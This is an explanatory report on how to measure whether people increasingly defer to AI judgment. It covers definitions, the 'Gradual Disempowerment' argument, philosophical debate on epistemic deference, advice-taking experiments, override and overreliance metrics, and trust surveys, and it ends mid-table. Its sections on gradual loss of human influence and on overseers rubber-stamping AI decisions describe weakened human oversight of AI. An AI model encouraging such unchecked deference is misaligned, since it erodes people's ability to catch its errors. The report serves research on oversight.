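# Measurable indicators of growing societal deference to AI judgment

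## What deference to AI is and what an indicator of it must show

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's judgment in place of one's own, without independently checking it, on a question one could have judged oneself. A radiologist who signs off a scan because the software flagged nothing is deferring, and so is an official who adopts a chatbot's reading of a regulation without consulting the text. People have long deferred to doctors, lawyers and reference books. AI systems differ mainly in their range, since one product can now offer answers in almost any field. Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments on when people follow machine advice, and philosophers debate when people should. AI risk researchers took up the subject later, out of concern about institutions in which nearly everyone defers to AI.

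An indicator is a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly to see whether something is growing. Deference is hard to measure because it consists largely of people not doing things, such as taking a second look at a scan or calling a colleague. Logs and surveys mostly record what people did, so it is easy to count a related behaviour and call it deference.

### Use, trust, reliance, deference and delegation

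A hospital doctor has a patient with chest pain and a diagnostic tool that lists likely causes. When she opens the tool and reads the list, she is using it. Use means consulting or running an AI system, whatever she then does with its output. Over some months she comes to believe that the tool's lists are usually right. This is trust, a stated or felt confidence that the output is right or in one's interest. When the tool ranks a blood clot in the lung first and she treats for a clot, she is relying on it. Reliance means acting on the output, and she may still have read the scan herself and reached the same view. She defers once she stops reading scans that she is trained to read and treats whatever the tool ranks first. If the hospital then lets the tool order blood tests and scans for every arriving patient with chest pain, it is delegating. Delegation means handing over a task or decision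 in advance, so that no human judges each step.

The steps need not come in that order, and any of them can occur without the one before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on advice from AI, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as the doctor would if hospital protocol required her to follow the list. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge. Delegation is easier to observe than trust because it shows in how users allocate control, as *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) points out.

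The boundary between reliance and deference is the hardest to draw because the two look the same from the outside and differ only in how much the person checks. Psychologists make a related distinction. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a narrow piece of work but keeps control of the problem. For example, a doctor who uses a calculator to adjust a dose still decides whether the drug is the right one. In "cognitive surrender", a term that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) takes from the researchers Shaw and Nave, a person adopts the AI's output as their own answer with minimal scrutiny. Surrender is close to deference as defined here, but the word implies a loss, whereas deference can be sensible.

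Other papers define these terms differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference as relying on another entity because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. That would include a patient who cannot read a scan, whom the narrower definition excludes because she had no judgment of her own to replace. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts accepting a single AI-proposed answer as delegation, which this report would call reliance or deference. Two studies that report a "delegation rate" may therefore have measured different things.

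Utah has authorised a pilot that delegates prescribing to an AI in stages. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve every acne prescription that Nolla Health's AI writes for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs written state approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. If the physicians see the AI's prescription before they form a view, they could reach 95% agreement because the AI prescribes very well or because they approve its prescriptions without checking them.

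### Why adoption figures do not show deference

The most widely available numbers measure use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 38% who used AI in 2023. The survey reports that over 80% use AI professionally, double the 2023 share, but its 2026 figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered, while the 2023 figure counts only users.

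Physicians' most common use of AI, at 39%, is summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That 17% includes both doctors who read every suggestion and reject it and doctors who no longer read scans unaided, so it does not measure deference. Deference could grow without any rise in adoption if the same doctors checked AI output less. Average deference among users could also fall as adoption rose if new users were warier than early ones. This would be a composition effect, a change in an average caused by who is counted rather than by anyone behaving differently.

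*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, raises the same difficulty for society at large. The post argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would see this as a gain.

Counting how often people accept AI advice comes closer to measuring deference, but careful and careless people alike accept advice when it is good. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI almost always answered wrongly. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer. In their first study, with 314 people, participants without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of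 the time. In a second study, which used wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%.

In a later experiment with 812 people, and no money at stake, 28% of answers were correct without AI and 10% with it, while average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised accuracy among those with AI to 17%, and they asked for its advice slightly less often. The researchers built the task to make the AI fail, so these figures show that people will defer to bad advice, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. Unlike a plain acceptance rate, the design does reveal overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice. Experimenters have formulas for both overreliance and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice.

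### Why anyone wants to track it

One reason to measure deference is practical. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI tool's mistakes needs to know if they have stopped catching them. Another reason concerns whole societies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states it most fully.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need them. States have needed soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population educated and productive. States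 funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and the paper describes them as a partial preview of what happens when the need for people weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over much of the labour and thinking, human influence weakens by both routes. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The damage also spreads, because a company with economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion. If this process continues until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, they consider the result an existential catastrophe.

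The loss could come about without a machine revolt, and "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", through many small shifts, each sensible for whoever makes it. A firm hands purchasing to an AI because its rivals have. Politicians keep their formal powers but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Elections go on as before and economic growth may be strong, so the usual statistics would not reveal the growing deference to AI. The paper therefore asks for new measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

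The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels and includes no measurement showing that the process is under way. The concern is common enough among specialists that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, lists loss of human agency among its risks and describes it partly as people delegating key decisions to AI. One commenter in the study imagines people handing decisions to the same tools from two companies, which would increase the owners' influence and weaken users' critical thinking.

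Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance and conflicting interpretations, and individuals may react against whatever seems to limit their freedom. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to fail because those who resist will lose ground to competitors who do not. Evidence could partly settle this disagreement, but an indicator that can only go up, such as the number of people who have ever tried a chatbot, would not help.

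### When deference is warranted

Kulveit and colleagues themselves allow that a culture full of AI advisers and companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Philosophers have gone further and asked whether people sometimes ought to defer. Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the strong version of the case, which he goes on to reject:

1. An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than you to reach the truth in some field, that can and will help you do so, and that you correctly recognise as such.
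2. What counts is reliability and a superior position. The source need not have beliefs or intend to communicate, so some AI systems can qualify within their field.
3. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict.
4. Weighing your own evidence alongside the verdict lowers your accuracy.
5. You should therefore let the verdict replace your own reasons.

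Lange calls the conclusion AI Preemptionism. It extends a thesis about authorities in general to machines. Linda Zagzebski defended that thesis in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), modeling it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority.

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the tool is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. The doctor will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the tool, but only 87.5% of the time if she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements. This difference supports the argument. However, she would be right 99% of the time if she could tell which disagreements were the tool's mistakes. The argument's weak point is its fourth premise, which assumes that she cannot.

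Lange raises several objections to preemption. No authority is infallible, and the user may have relevant information that the authority lacks. He argues that a system's excellent record makes this worse, because users will assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Preemption can also trap people in a community that trusts the wrong source, and AI systems may shape what users see without showing the hesitation or self-doubt that would put them on guard. The last objection, which Christoph Jäger raised against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that people who discard their own reasons may be left without understanding. A doctor can often reconstruct a colleague's thinking, but an opaque model may give her only a verdict. Chatbots now print explanations, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns that people treat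 the explanation as a further authority, which is no substitute for being able to assess it.

In Lange's own view, the user should treat the AI's output as a weighty reason alongside their other reasons, rather than as a replacement for them. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated field, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange claims that this approach helps experts maintain their skills, gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral values, and explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He doubts that many current systems qualify, though narrow medical imaging tools come closest. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, ongoing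 checks of that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disputes an earlier step in the argument, denying that an AI system can have genuine epistemic expertise however accurate its predictions are. Lange answers such doubts by saying that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so accounts of authority that require beliefs must be wrong. This reply is weak, because people can treat something as an authority when it isn't one. The appeal to reliability is stronger, because a patient choosing between a tool that misses 5% of tumours and a doctor who misses 20% has little reason to care whether the tool has beliefs.

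Blind deference is hard to measure because a doctor who defers blindly and one who follows Lange's rule behave differently only when one of the exceptions arises. A rising rate of unchecked acceptance might mean that doctors have grown careless or that the tool has improved, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### What makes an indicator good

The physician survey is a fair measure of AI use but a poor measure of deference. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing more directly for "rubber-stamping", the approval of AI decisions without real review, by sending the human overseer cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do (a planted-error test). A reply to the post points out that this test would miss failures with institutional causes, such as when an overseer spots the error but fears being held liable for acting on it.

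An indicator should also change only when the behaviour it measures changes. The American Medical Association added an "unsure" option to its physician survey in 2024. In 2026 it lengthened the list of applications from 15 to 17 and began including partly completed questionnaires. It warns that the changes to its questions limit strict comparison between years, and that some of the increase in reported use may reflect physicians recognising AI in tools they already had.

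An indicator's coverage is separate from how well it measures deference. The survey's 1,692 respondents were American physicians who volunteered, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Its results can't be assumed to hold for nurses, patients or other countries. A planted-error test in one hospital may measure deference very well, but only among forty people.

Finally, an indicator has to change early enough for someone to act on it. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Suppose the outcome is that doctors act on wrong AI advice more often. The share of AI outputs they check might fall months before, which would make it a leading indicator. The share of wrong advice they accept would be coincident, and malpractice claims would lag, perhaps by years. The labels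 depend on the outcome chosen, so malpractice claims might be a leading indicator of a change in the law. Showing that a measure is leading requires records of both the measure and the outcome over a period in which the outcome changed.

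## Measuring how far advice moves a decision

To show that advice changed someone's mind, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another record this initial opinion with a simple experiment, and most research on AI advice now uses the same one. The experiment yields several measures of reliance. Hospitals and companies can compute the simplest ones from their ordinary records, but these are also the easiest to misread.

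### The judge-advisor experiment

In the design psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant (the judge) first answers a question alone. The judge then sees an answer from a person or program (the advisor) and gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The procedure in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical of recent work with AI. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation and, to show that they had read it, had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

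*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used the design outside the laboratory, in two quiz tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer. Only the final answer scored points. Gor and colleagues treat the difference between the first and final answers as the effect of the AI, since the same team answers the same question before and after the advice. However, part of the difference may come from further discussion. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had at first.

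The design requires people to form their own opinion first, a step that a deferring person skips. A doctor who would normally glance at the software's answer and move on must now commit to a judgment, and may then be reluctant to abandon it. The experiment therefore measures how readily people give up an opinion they already hold, and may understate how often they would accept the AI's answer if nobody had asked for theirs.

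### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually report the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a buyer guesses that a repair will cost 40 pounds, an AI estimates 60, and the buyer settles on 55. The buyer has moved 15 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A buyer who stayed at 40 would score 0, and one who adopted 60 would score 1.

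*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Averaging one's own estimate with an equally good, independent one would mean moving 50% of the way, so people tend to give advice less weight than would serve them. The advisor's description was the only unique predictor of the overall weight people gave advice. Age, gender and cultural individualism had no effect. If AI products gain a better reputation, people may therefore give the same advice more weight.

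The formula breaks down when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero. If they are nearly equal, a small revision produces an absurd weight. For example, a buyer who guesses 40, hears 41 and settles on 45 has a weight of 5. People can also move away from the advice. A buyer who hears 60 and drops from 40 to 30 should have a weight of −0.5, but some versions of the formula ignore the sign. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) includes one such version in a list of reliance measures. It would give this buyer 0.5, the same as someone who went up to 50.

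Researchers discard some such cases and trim others. In an experiment on forecasting, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out gaps of less than five units and cuts off scores below 0 or above 1. This gives a weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The paper also uses a different method, estimating a single pooled weight, which gives 0.55 for the personal AI (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.70). An apparent rise from 0.41 to 0.55 between two surveys could therefore come entirely from a change of method.

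Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, would replace the ratio with a regression. They predict the final answer from the first answer and the advice, and use the coefficient on the advice as its weight. The model allows for differences between individuals, can handle several advisors at once, and avoids dividing by a tiny gap between the first answer and the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* fits weights of this general sort for participants who saw forecasts from both an "enterprise AI" and a personal AI. The weights are 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. With these weights, someone who started at 100 and saw forecasts of 120 from the enterprise AI and 90 from the personal AI would end near 104.6.

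An average weight can also hide differences between individuals. A mean of 0.4 might come from a group in which everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or from one in which 40% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. The second group contains far more people who may be deferring. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, examined more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. It recorded whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised, and how far those who compromised moved. Compromise was the most common response and outright adoption was fairly rare, but studies and participants varied widely, and in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. The share of people who adopt advice outright is more useful than the mean for tracking deference, though some of them will have checked the advice first.

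Advice can have an effect even when its measured weight is zero. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, varied how far the advice lay from people's first estimates. People gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance. When the advice was very close, they often kept their first answer but became more confident in it. This can do harm, as Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments show. Players missed 3.9% of opportunities to take up a correct AI answer overall, but 64.5% when one of the two AIs repeated the team's own wrong answer. The weight of advice would not register the influence of an AI that confirms a mistake.

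The distance between advice and a user's initial estimate also affects trends in the average weight given to advice. If an AI improves and its estimates move closer to those of competent users, that average may change even though users treat advice at any given distance as before.

### Agreement, switching and error

Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a doctor diagnoses a fracture, so researchers count cases instead of measuring partial movement toward the advice. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Where the AI issues recommendations that people accept or set aside, the override rate is the share they set aside, or one minus the agreement rate. The switch rate is calculated only from cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

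Measures of agreement and switching do not account for who was right, but overreliance and underreliance rates do. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. An AI that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, so the two rates need separate denominators.

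Papers use different denominators to calculate overreliance. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 40 of them, the user has already made the same mistake and keeps that answer. On the other 60, the user is right at first but switches to the wrong answer 15 times. The user has accepted wrong advice 55 times, an overreliance rate of 55%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's, so its rate would be 15 out of 60, or 25%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves the term for people who were right and let wrong advice change their minds. On yes-or-no questions, this definition covers the same 15 cases. On questions with more options, a person can also swap one wrong answer for another, which *Adjust for Trust* would count and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* would not.

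The 55% figure measures how often the AI's errors remain after human review, which is what a patient would care about. The 25% figure comes closer to measuring how often the AI misled someone. An organisation that knows which advice was wrong can compute the first figure from a log of decisions, but to compute the second it also needs a record of people's initial answers.

### Why a falling override rate can mislead

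In a hypothetical office, staff review 1,000 AI recommendations a year. In the first year, 200 recommendations are wrong, and staff accept 60 of them. The other 800 are right, and staff accept 720. Staff therefore override 140 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones, an override rate of 22%. The supplier improves the AI before the second year, and the table shows two ways that year might go.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same habits | Year 2, weaker review |
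|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| Right recommendations | 800 | 950 | 950 |
| Right ones accepted | 720 | 855 | 830 |
| Override rate | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| Overreliance rate | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 10% | 12.6% |

If the AI improves and staff keep the same habits, the override rate falls from 22% to 13%, even though staff still accept 30% of wrong advice and reject 10% of right advice. If their review weakens, the override rate is also 13%, but staff now accept 80% of wrong advice. A manager who looked only at the override rate could not tell the two cases apart.

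The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the overreliance rate and *u* the underreliance rate. Then:

override rate = *e*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *e*)*u*

With *e* at 5% and the override rate at 13%, overreliance could be anything from 0 to 100%, so long as underreliance is between about 8.4% and 13.7%. The formula also shows that the override rate becomes a worse guide to overreliance as the AI improves. If underreliance stays the same, going from catching every error to catching none lowers the override rate by 20 percentage points when a fifth of recommendations are wrong, but by only 5 points when one in 20 is wrong. This limitation applies to the override rates that hospitals report for medical alerts.

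Interpreting an acceptance or override rate requires a record of whether the AI was right. These records are often incomplete. Disagreement tends to prompt an investigation, but a mistake that the AI and the reviewer share may never be discovered. If such mistakes are missed, the measured overreliance rate will be too low. The AI also makes fewer errors as it improves, so the estimate becomes less precise. An overreliance rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when it is based on 200 wrong recommendations, and about 13 points when it is based on 50.

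Even a complete record would not show why overreliance rose to 80%. The staff may have stopped checking, or the improved AI may no longer make blatant errors, leaving only those that would have fooled the same staff a year earlier. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, expect something like the second from more capable systems, whose mistakes become harder to spot as their output grows more convincing. To separate the two explanations, evaluators have to hold the difficulty of the errors constant, for instance by planting known ones.

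A higher overreliance rate also doesn't mean that staff accept a greater number of AI errors. Staff with the weaker review accept 40 errors, down from 60 in the first year. But they also reject 120 correct recommendations, up from 80, so their total mistakes rise from 140 to 160. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made only 50 mistakes. Whether the office is worse off than before depends on how much harm rejecting good advice does compared with accepting bad advice.

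### What the first opinion adds

If the office's staff would have reached the AI's answer by themselves in most of the cases they accepted, deference would explain little of their high acceptance rate. Campagner and colleagues found this pattern in medicine when they reanalysed four studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each study, the clinicians gave a diagnosis or rating, saw the AI's, and answered again.

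| Study | Final answers matching the AI | First answers changed | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |

The clinicians agreed with the AI most of the time, but they changed their first answers in only 6% to 24% of cases. In the knee study, the clearest example, the 12 radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Two judges that accurate would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were unrelated and neither knew the other's answer, so the study's 71% agreement is weak evidence that the AI influenced the radiologists.

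The influence index in the table makes this kind of correction. It is the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and the clinicians' final answers, minus the same measure for their first answers. A positive value means that seeing the AI's output moved clinicians' answers towards it, whether or not it was right.

Campagner and colleagues also measure automation bias, comparing the odds that a clinician who was right switched to wrong advice with the odds that the clinician kept the right answer. This measure was below 1 in all four studies, with a high of 0.30 for the heart traces, so clinicians kept a right answer more often than they dropped it. A matching measure of "self-anchoring" compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer against correct advice with the odds of changing it. It was 6.94 for the knee scans, and Campagner and colleagues conclude that those radiologists too often overlooked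 good advice. It was 0.20 for the spine X-rays, though that study had only seven orthopaedists judging 12 images.

One measure, "deference strength", is the share of all recommendations after which a person changes their answer to match the AI's. It ranged from 3% for the knee scans to 19% for the X-rays. It counts only cases where someone gives up a view they have already formed, so it would miss a clinician who never formed one. Clinicians in all four studies had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the studies' low figures do not show how they would behave in a busy clinic with the AI's output already on the screen.

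Campagner and colleagues' most ambitious measure, "appropriate influence", tries to capture how well people sort good advice from bad. It starts from the share of cases in which the person did one of these things:

- moved from a wrong answer to the AI's right one
- kept a right answer against wrong advice
- reached the right answer although both had been wrong
- grew more confident when both were right
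- grew less confident when both were wrong

It then subtracts the result expected by chance if the person's decisions and the AI's were independent and confidence were equally likely to rise or fall. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The heart-trace study scored 0.04, and the other three scored below zero, with the knee scans lowest at −0.59.

These low scores partly reflect how the measure works. A radiologist who is already right and fully confident cannot become more confident when a correct AI agrees, so the case adds nothing to the score. Experts facing easy cases will score badly for that reason alone. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people and AIs tend to find the same scans easy. The counts of changed answers are simpler and probably a safer basis for comparing one year with the next.

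### What reviews find about how studies measure reliance

Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. About ten used a newer pair of measures based on people's first answers: the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right, and the share of right first answers that they keep when it is wrong. The review left out studies that measured only agreement or switching, so studies in the wider literature probably take account of whether the advice was correct even less often.

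Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a first answer before showing the advice, which is a strength. But 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis add that most of this research looks at one-off interactions, and that few studies follow how reliance develops as people gain experience with a system. The experiments can therefore supply well-defined measures of deference, but they cannot show whether it is growing. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same test on comparable people over several years, with advice of known quality.

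Most of the experiments also leave out delegation, because a judge who receives advice still makes the decision. Gor and colleagues measured both advice-taking and delegation. On their quick-fire questions, an AI teammate could answer without the players' approval, and their only control was to mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best. Muted AIs still offered suggestions on the discussion questions, so a team could stop an AI from answering alone and still take its advice.

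The judge-advisor design is harder to apply to chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, because it assumes a separate first answer, a single piece of advice and a final answer that is right or wrong. Someone planning a career change may exchange thirty messages with a chatbot, and the early replies can shape which options they consider. They may accept its account of the job market but reject its recommendation, and there may never be a correct answer to compare with theirs. Most experiments on chatbots have avoided these difficulties by asking people to judge whether factual statements are true.

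Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a chatbot's wording survives in the user's finished text, and how the chatbot's influence builds up over the turns of a conversation. Overlap in wording is easy to compute, but it is a doubtful measure of how far the user relied on the chatbot's judgment. A manager may decide alone whom to dismiss, then have a chatbot polish the dismissal letter and keep nearly all of its wording, while another may ask the chatbot whom to dismiss and then write the letter personally.

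For questions with no correct answer, they would define overreliance as relying on the chatbot and not getting the desired outcome. This makes the measure depend on luck. Someone who follows sound advice to apply for a job and loses out to a stronger candidate would count as overreliant, while someone who follows reckless investment advice and makes money would not. They also suggest recording whether users open the sources behind an answer. This is closer to the definition of deference, since it measures checking directly and doesn't require knowing the user's first opinion or who was right.

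## Surveys of trust in AI

Few researchers can observe whether people open the sources behind a chatbot's answer, but anyone with a modest budget can survey people about it. Surveys supply most of the figures that cover whole countries, and some pollsters repeat their questions often enough to show a trend. Surveys are best at measuring trust, which is partly a matter of what people say. A rise in stated trust would be evidence of growing deference only if people who trust AI more also act on its answers more and check them less. Experiments on investment advice suggest that even the link between trusting and acting is weak.

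### Trusting, asking, acting and checking

Pollsters can ask people whether they trust AI, whether they have used it for advice, whether they acted on the advice, and whether they checked it first. People may answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, so detecting deference requires knowing that someone acted on the advice without checking it. Most polls cover only trust and use.

Gallup and Edward Jones, a financial services firm, surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over about their trust in AI and use of it in March and April 2026. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (ABC News, 2026) reports that about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. About three in ten of all adults had "a great deal" or "some" confidence in AI's expertise for managing money, and only 3% had a great deal. According to the article's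 headline, people are using AI for this purpose but few trust it. However, adults with at least some confidence outnumber users, so they could include every user. The article does not report confidence among users separately, so it does not show whether people use AI without trusting it.

Trust and use diverge more clearly for human advisers. About eight in ten adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only about a third of advice-seekers had gone to one, while 73% had done their own research online. Cost probably explains much of this, since advisers can be expensive and chatbots can be cheap. If chatbot companies raised their prices, fewer people would consult AI about money even if their opinion of it stayed the same. The 73% figure is also hard to interpret because search engines now show AI-written answers, and respondents could truthfully report reading one as online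 research.

Use also varied with age. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial advice-seekers had gone to AI, compared with 16% of Gen X and 7% of baby boomers. As younger people replace older ones in the population, average use will rise even if nobody changes their habits, but this composition effect is slow. If younger adults replaced five baby boomers in every hundred advice-seekers, overall use would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points, so a five-point jump in a year would need another explanation.

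The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), came closer to asking whether people act on AI output and whether they check it, in a survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, while 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% knew they should check but were happy to decide without doing so.

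Both questions measure attitudes, not whether respondents have made decisions on AI output alone or whether they check it. Some of the willingness may also come from misunderstanding the law, since 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated and 32% thought they could get compensation if the advice harmed them. A public information campaign might therefore lower the 38% without changing anyone's view of how good the advice is.

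Small differences in reporting can also create false trends. International Adviser writes that two thirds of these investors "regularly" use AI for help with investing, but Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* describes the same finding as using it "occasionally or regularly". Comparing the first version with a later figure for regular use alone could wrongly suggest a steep fall in use.

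Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by Uswitch, a British price-comparison company, which found that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. This is a better question because it concerns something people did and covers both acting on the advice and failing to check it. But the article gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording, and Uswitch has a commercial interest in telling people to compare. Someone who looked the matter up in a book might also say they had no second opinion.

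Another weakness of the 18% figure is that it is a share of all adults, so it would rise if more people asked chatbots for personal advice, even if they checked that advice just as often. Since 43% of adults had asked for such advice, about 42% of those who asked had acted on it without a second opinion. If the share who ask rose to 60% and the 42% rate stayed the same, the share of all adults would rise from 18% to 25%. Finding out whether people are checking less therefore requires tracking the rate among those who ask.

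### What the repeated surveys have found

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI, runs a survey called the Global Pulse, designed to be repeated every two months. Participants rank people and institutions by how much they trust each to act in their best interest. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* reports that chatbots ranked second, behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. Participants also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them, by a statistically significant margin.

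The result concerns trust in chatbots' motives. Someone may believe that a chatbot is on their side but still expect it to get facts wrong, and so have good reason to check what it tells them. A chatbot's rank also depends on how much people trust the institutions it is compared with. Jackson notes that trust in existing institutions is at record lows, which may partly explain why chatbots placed second. If trust in faith leaders recovered, chatbots could drop a place even if just as many people trusted them as before. The share of people who trust chatbots would therefore be a safer figure to follow than their rank.

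When the Global Pulse survey asked directly whether people trusted AI more than their elected representatives, only 29% said no. The other 71% did not necessarily say yes, because the survey may have allowed other answers. It also asked whether various technologies are worth their risks, and none received strong support from more than 25% of people. The survey could therefore be cited as evidence either that the public trusts AI or that it is sceptical.

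Jackson regards the gap in trust between chatbots and their makers as unusual, because people normally trust a service about as much as the institution behind it. He suggests that personalised replies make chatbots seem caring, although chatbots, unlike doctors, owe users no duty of care. A simpler explanation may be that people judge a chatbot by using it and a company by what they read about it. A poll that asks about trust in "AI" mixes opinions of chatbots with opinions of their makers, and the two could move in opposite directions.

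Jackson's article gives one set of results, without a sample size or a list of countries, so it provides a starting point but not yet a trend. The survey's other questions, on whether people are turning to AI for personal guidance and whether AI agents are acting without human oversight, may prove more useful for tracking deference because they concern use and delegation.

Other large surveys report very different levels of trust. *Invisible AI*, a collection of polls compiled by the marketing agency DEJAN, includes figures from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, and from a study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. The table shows these figures beside those from the two financial surveys.

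| Survey | People asked | What they were asked about | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
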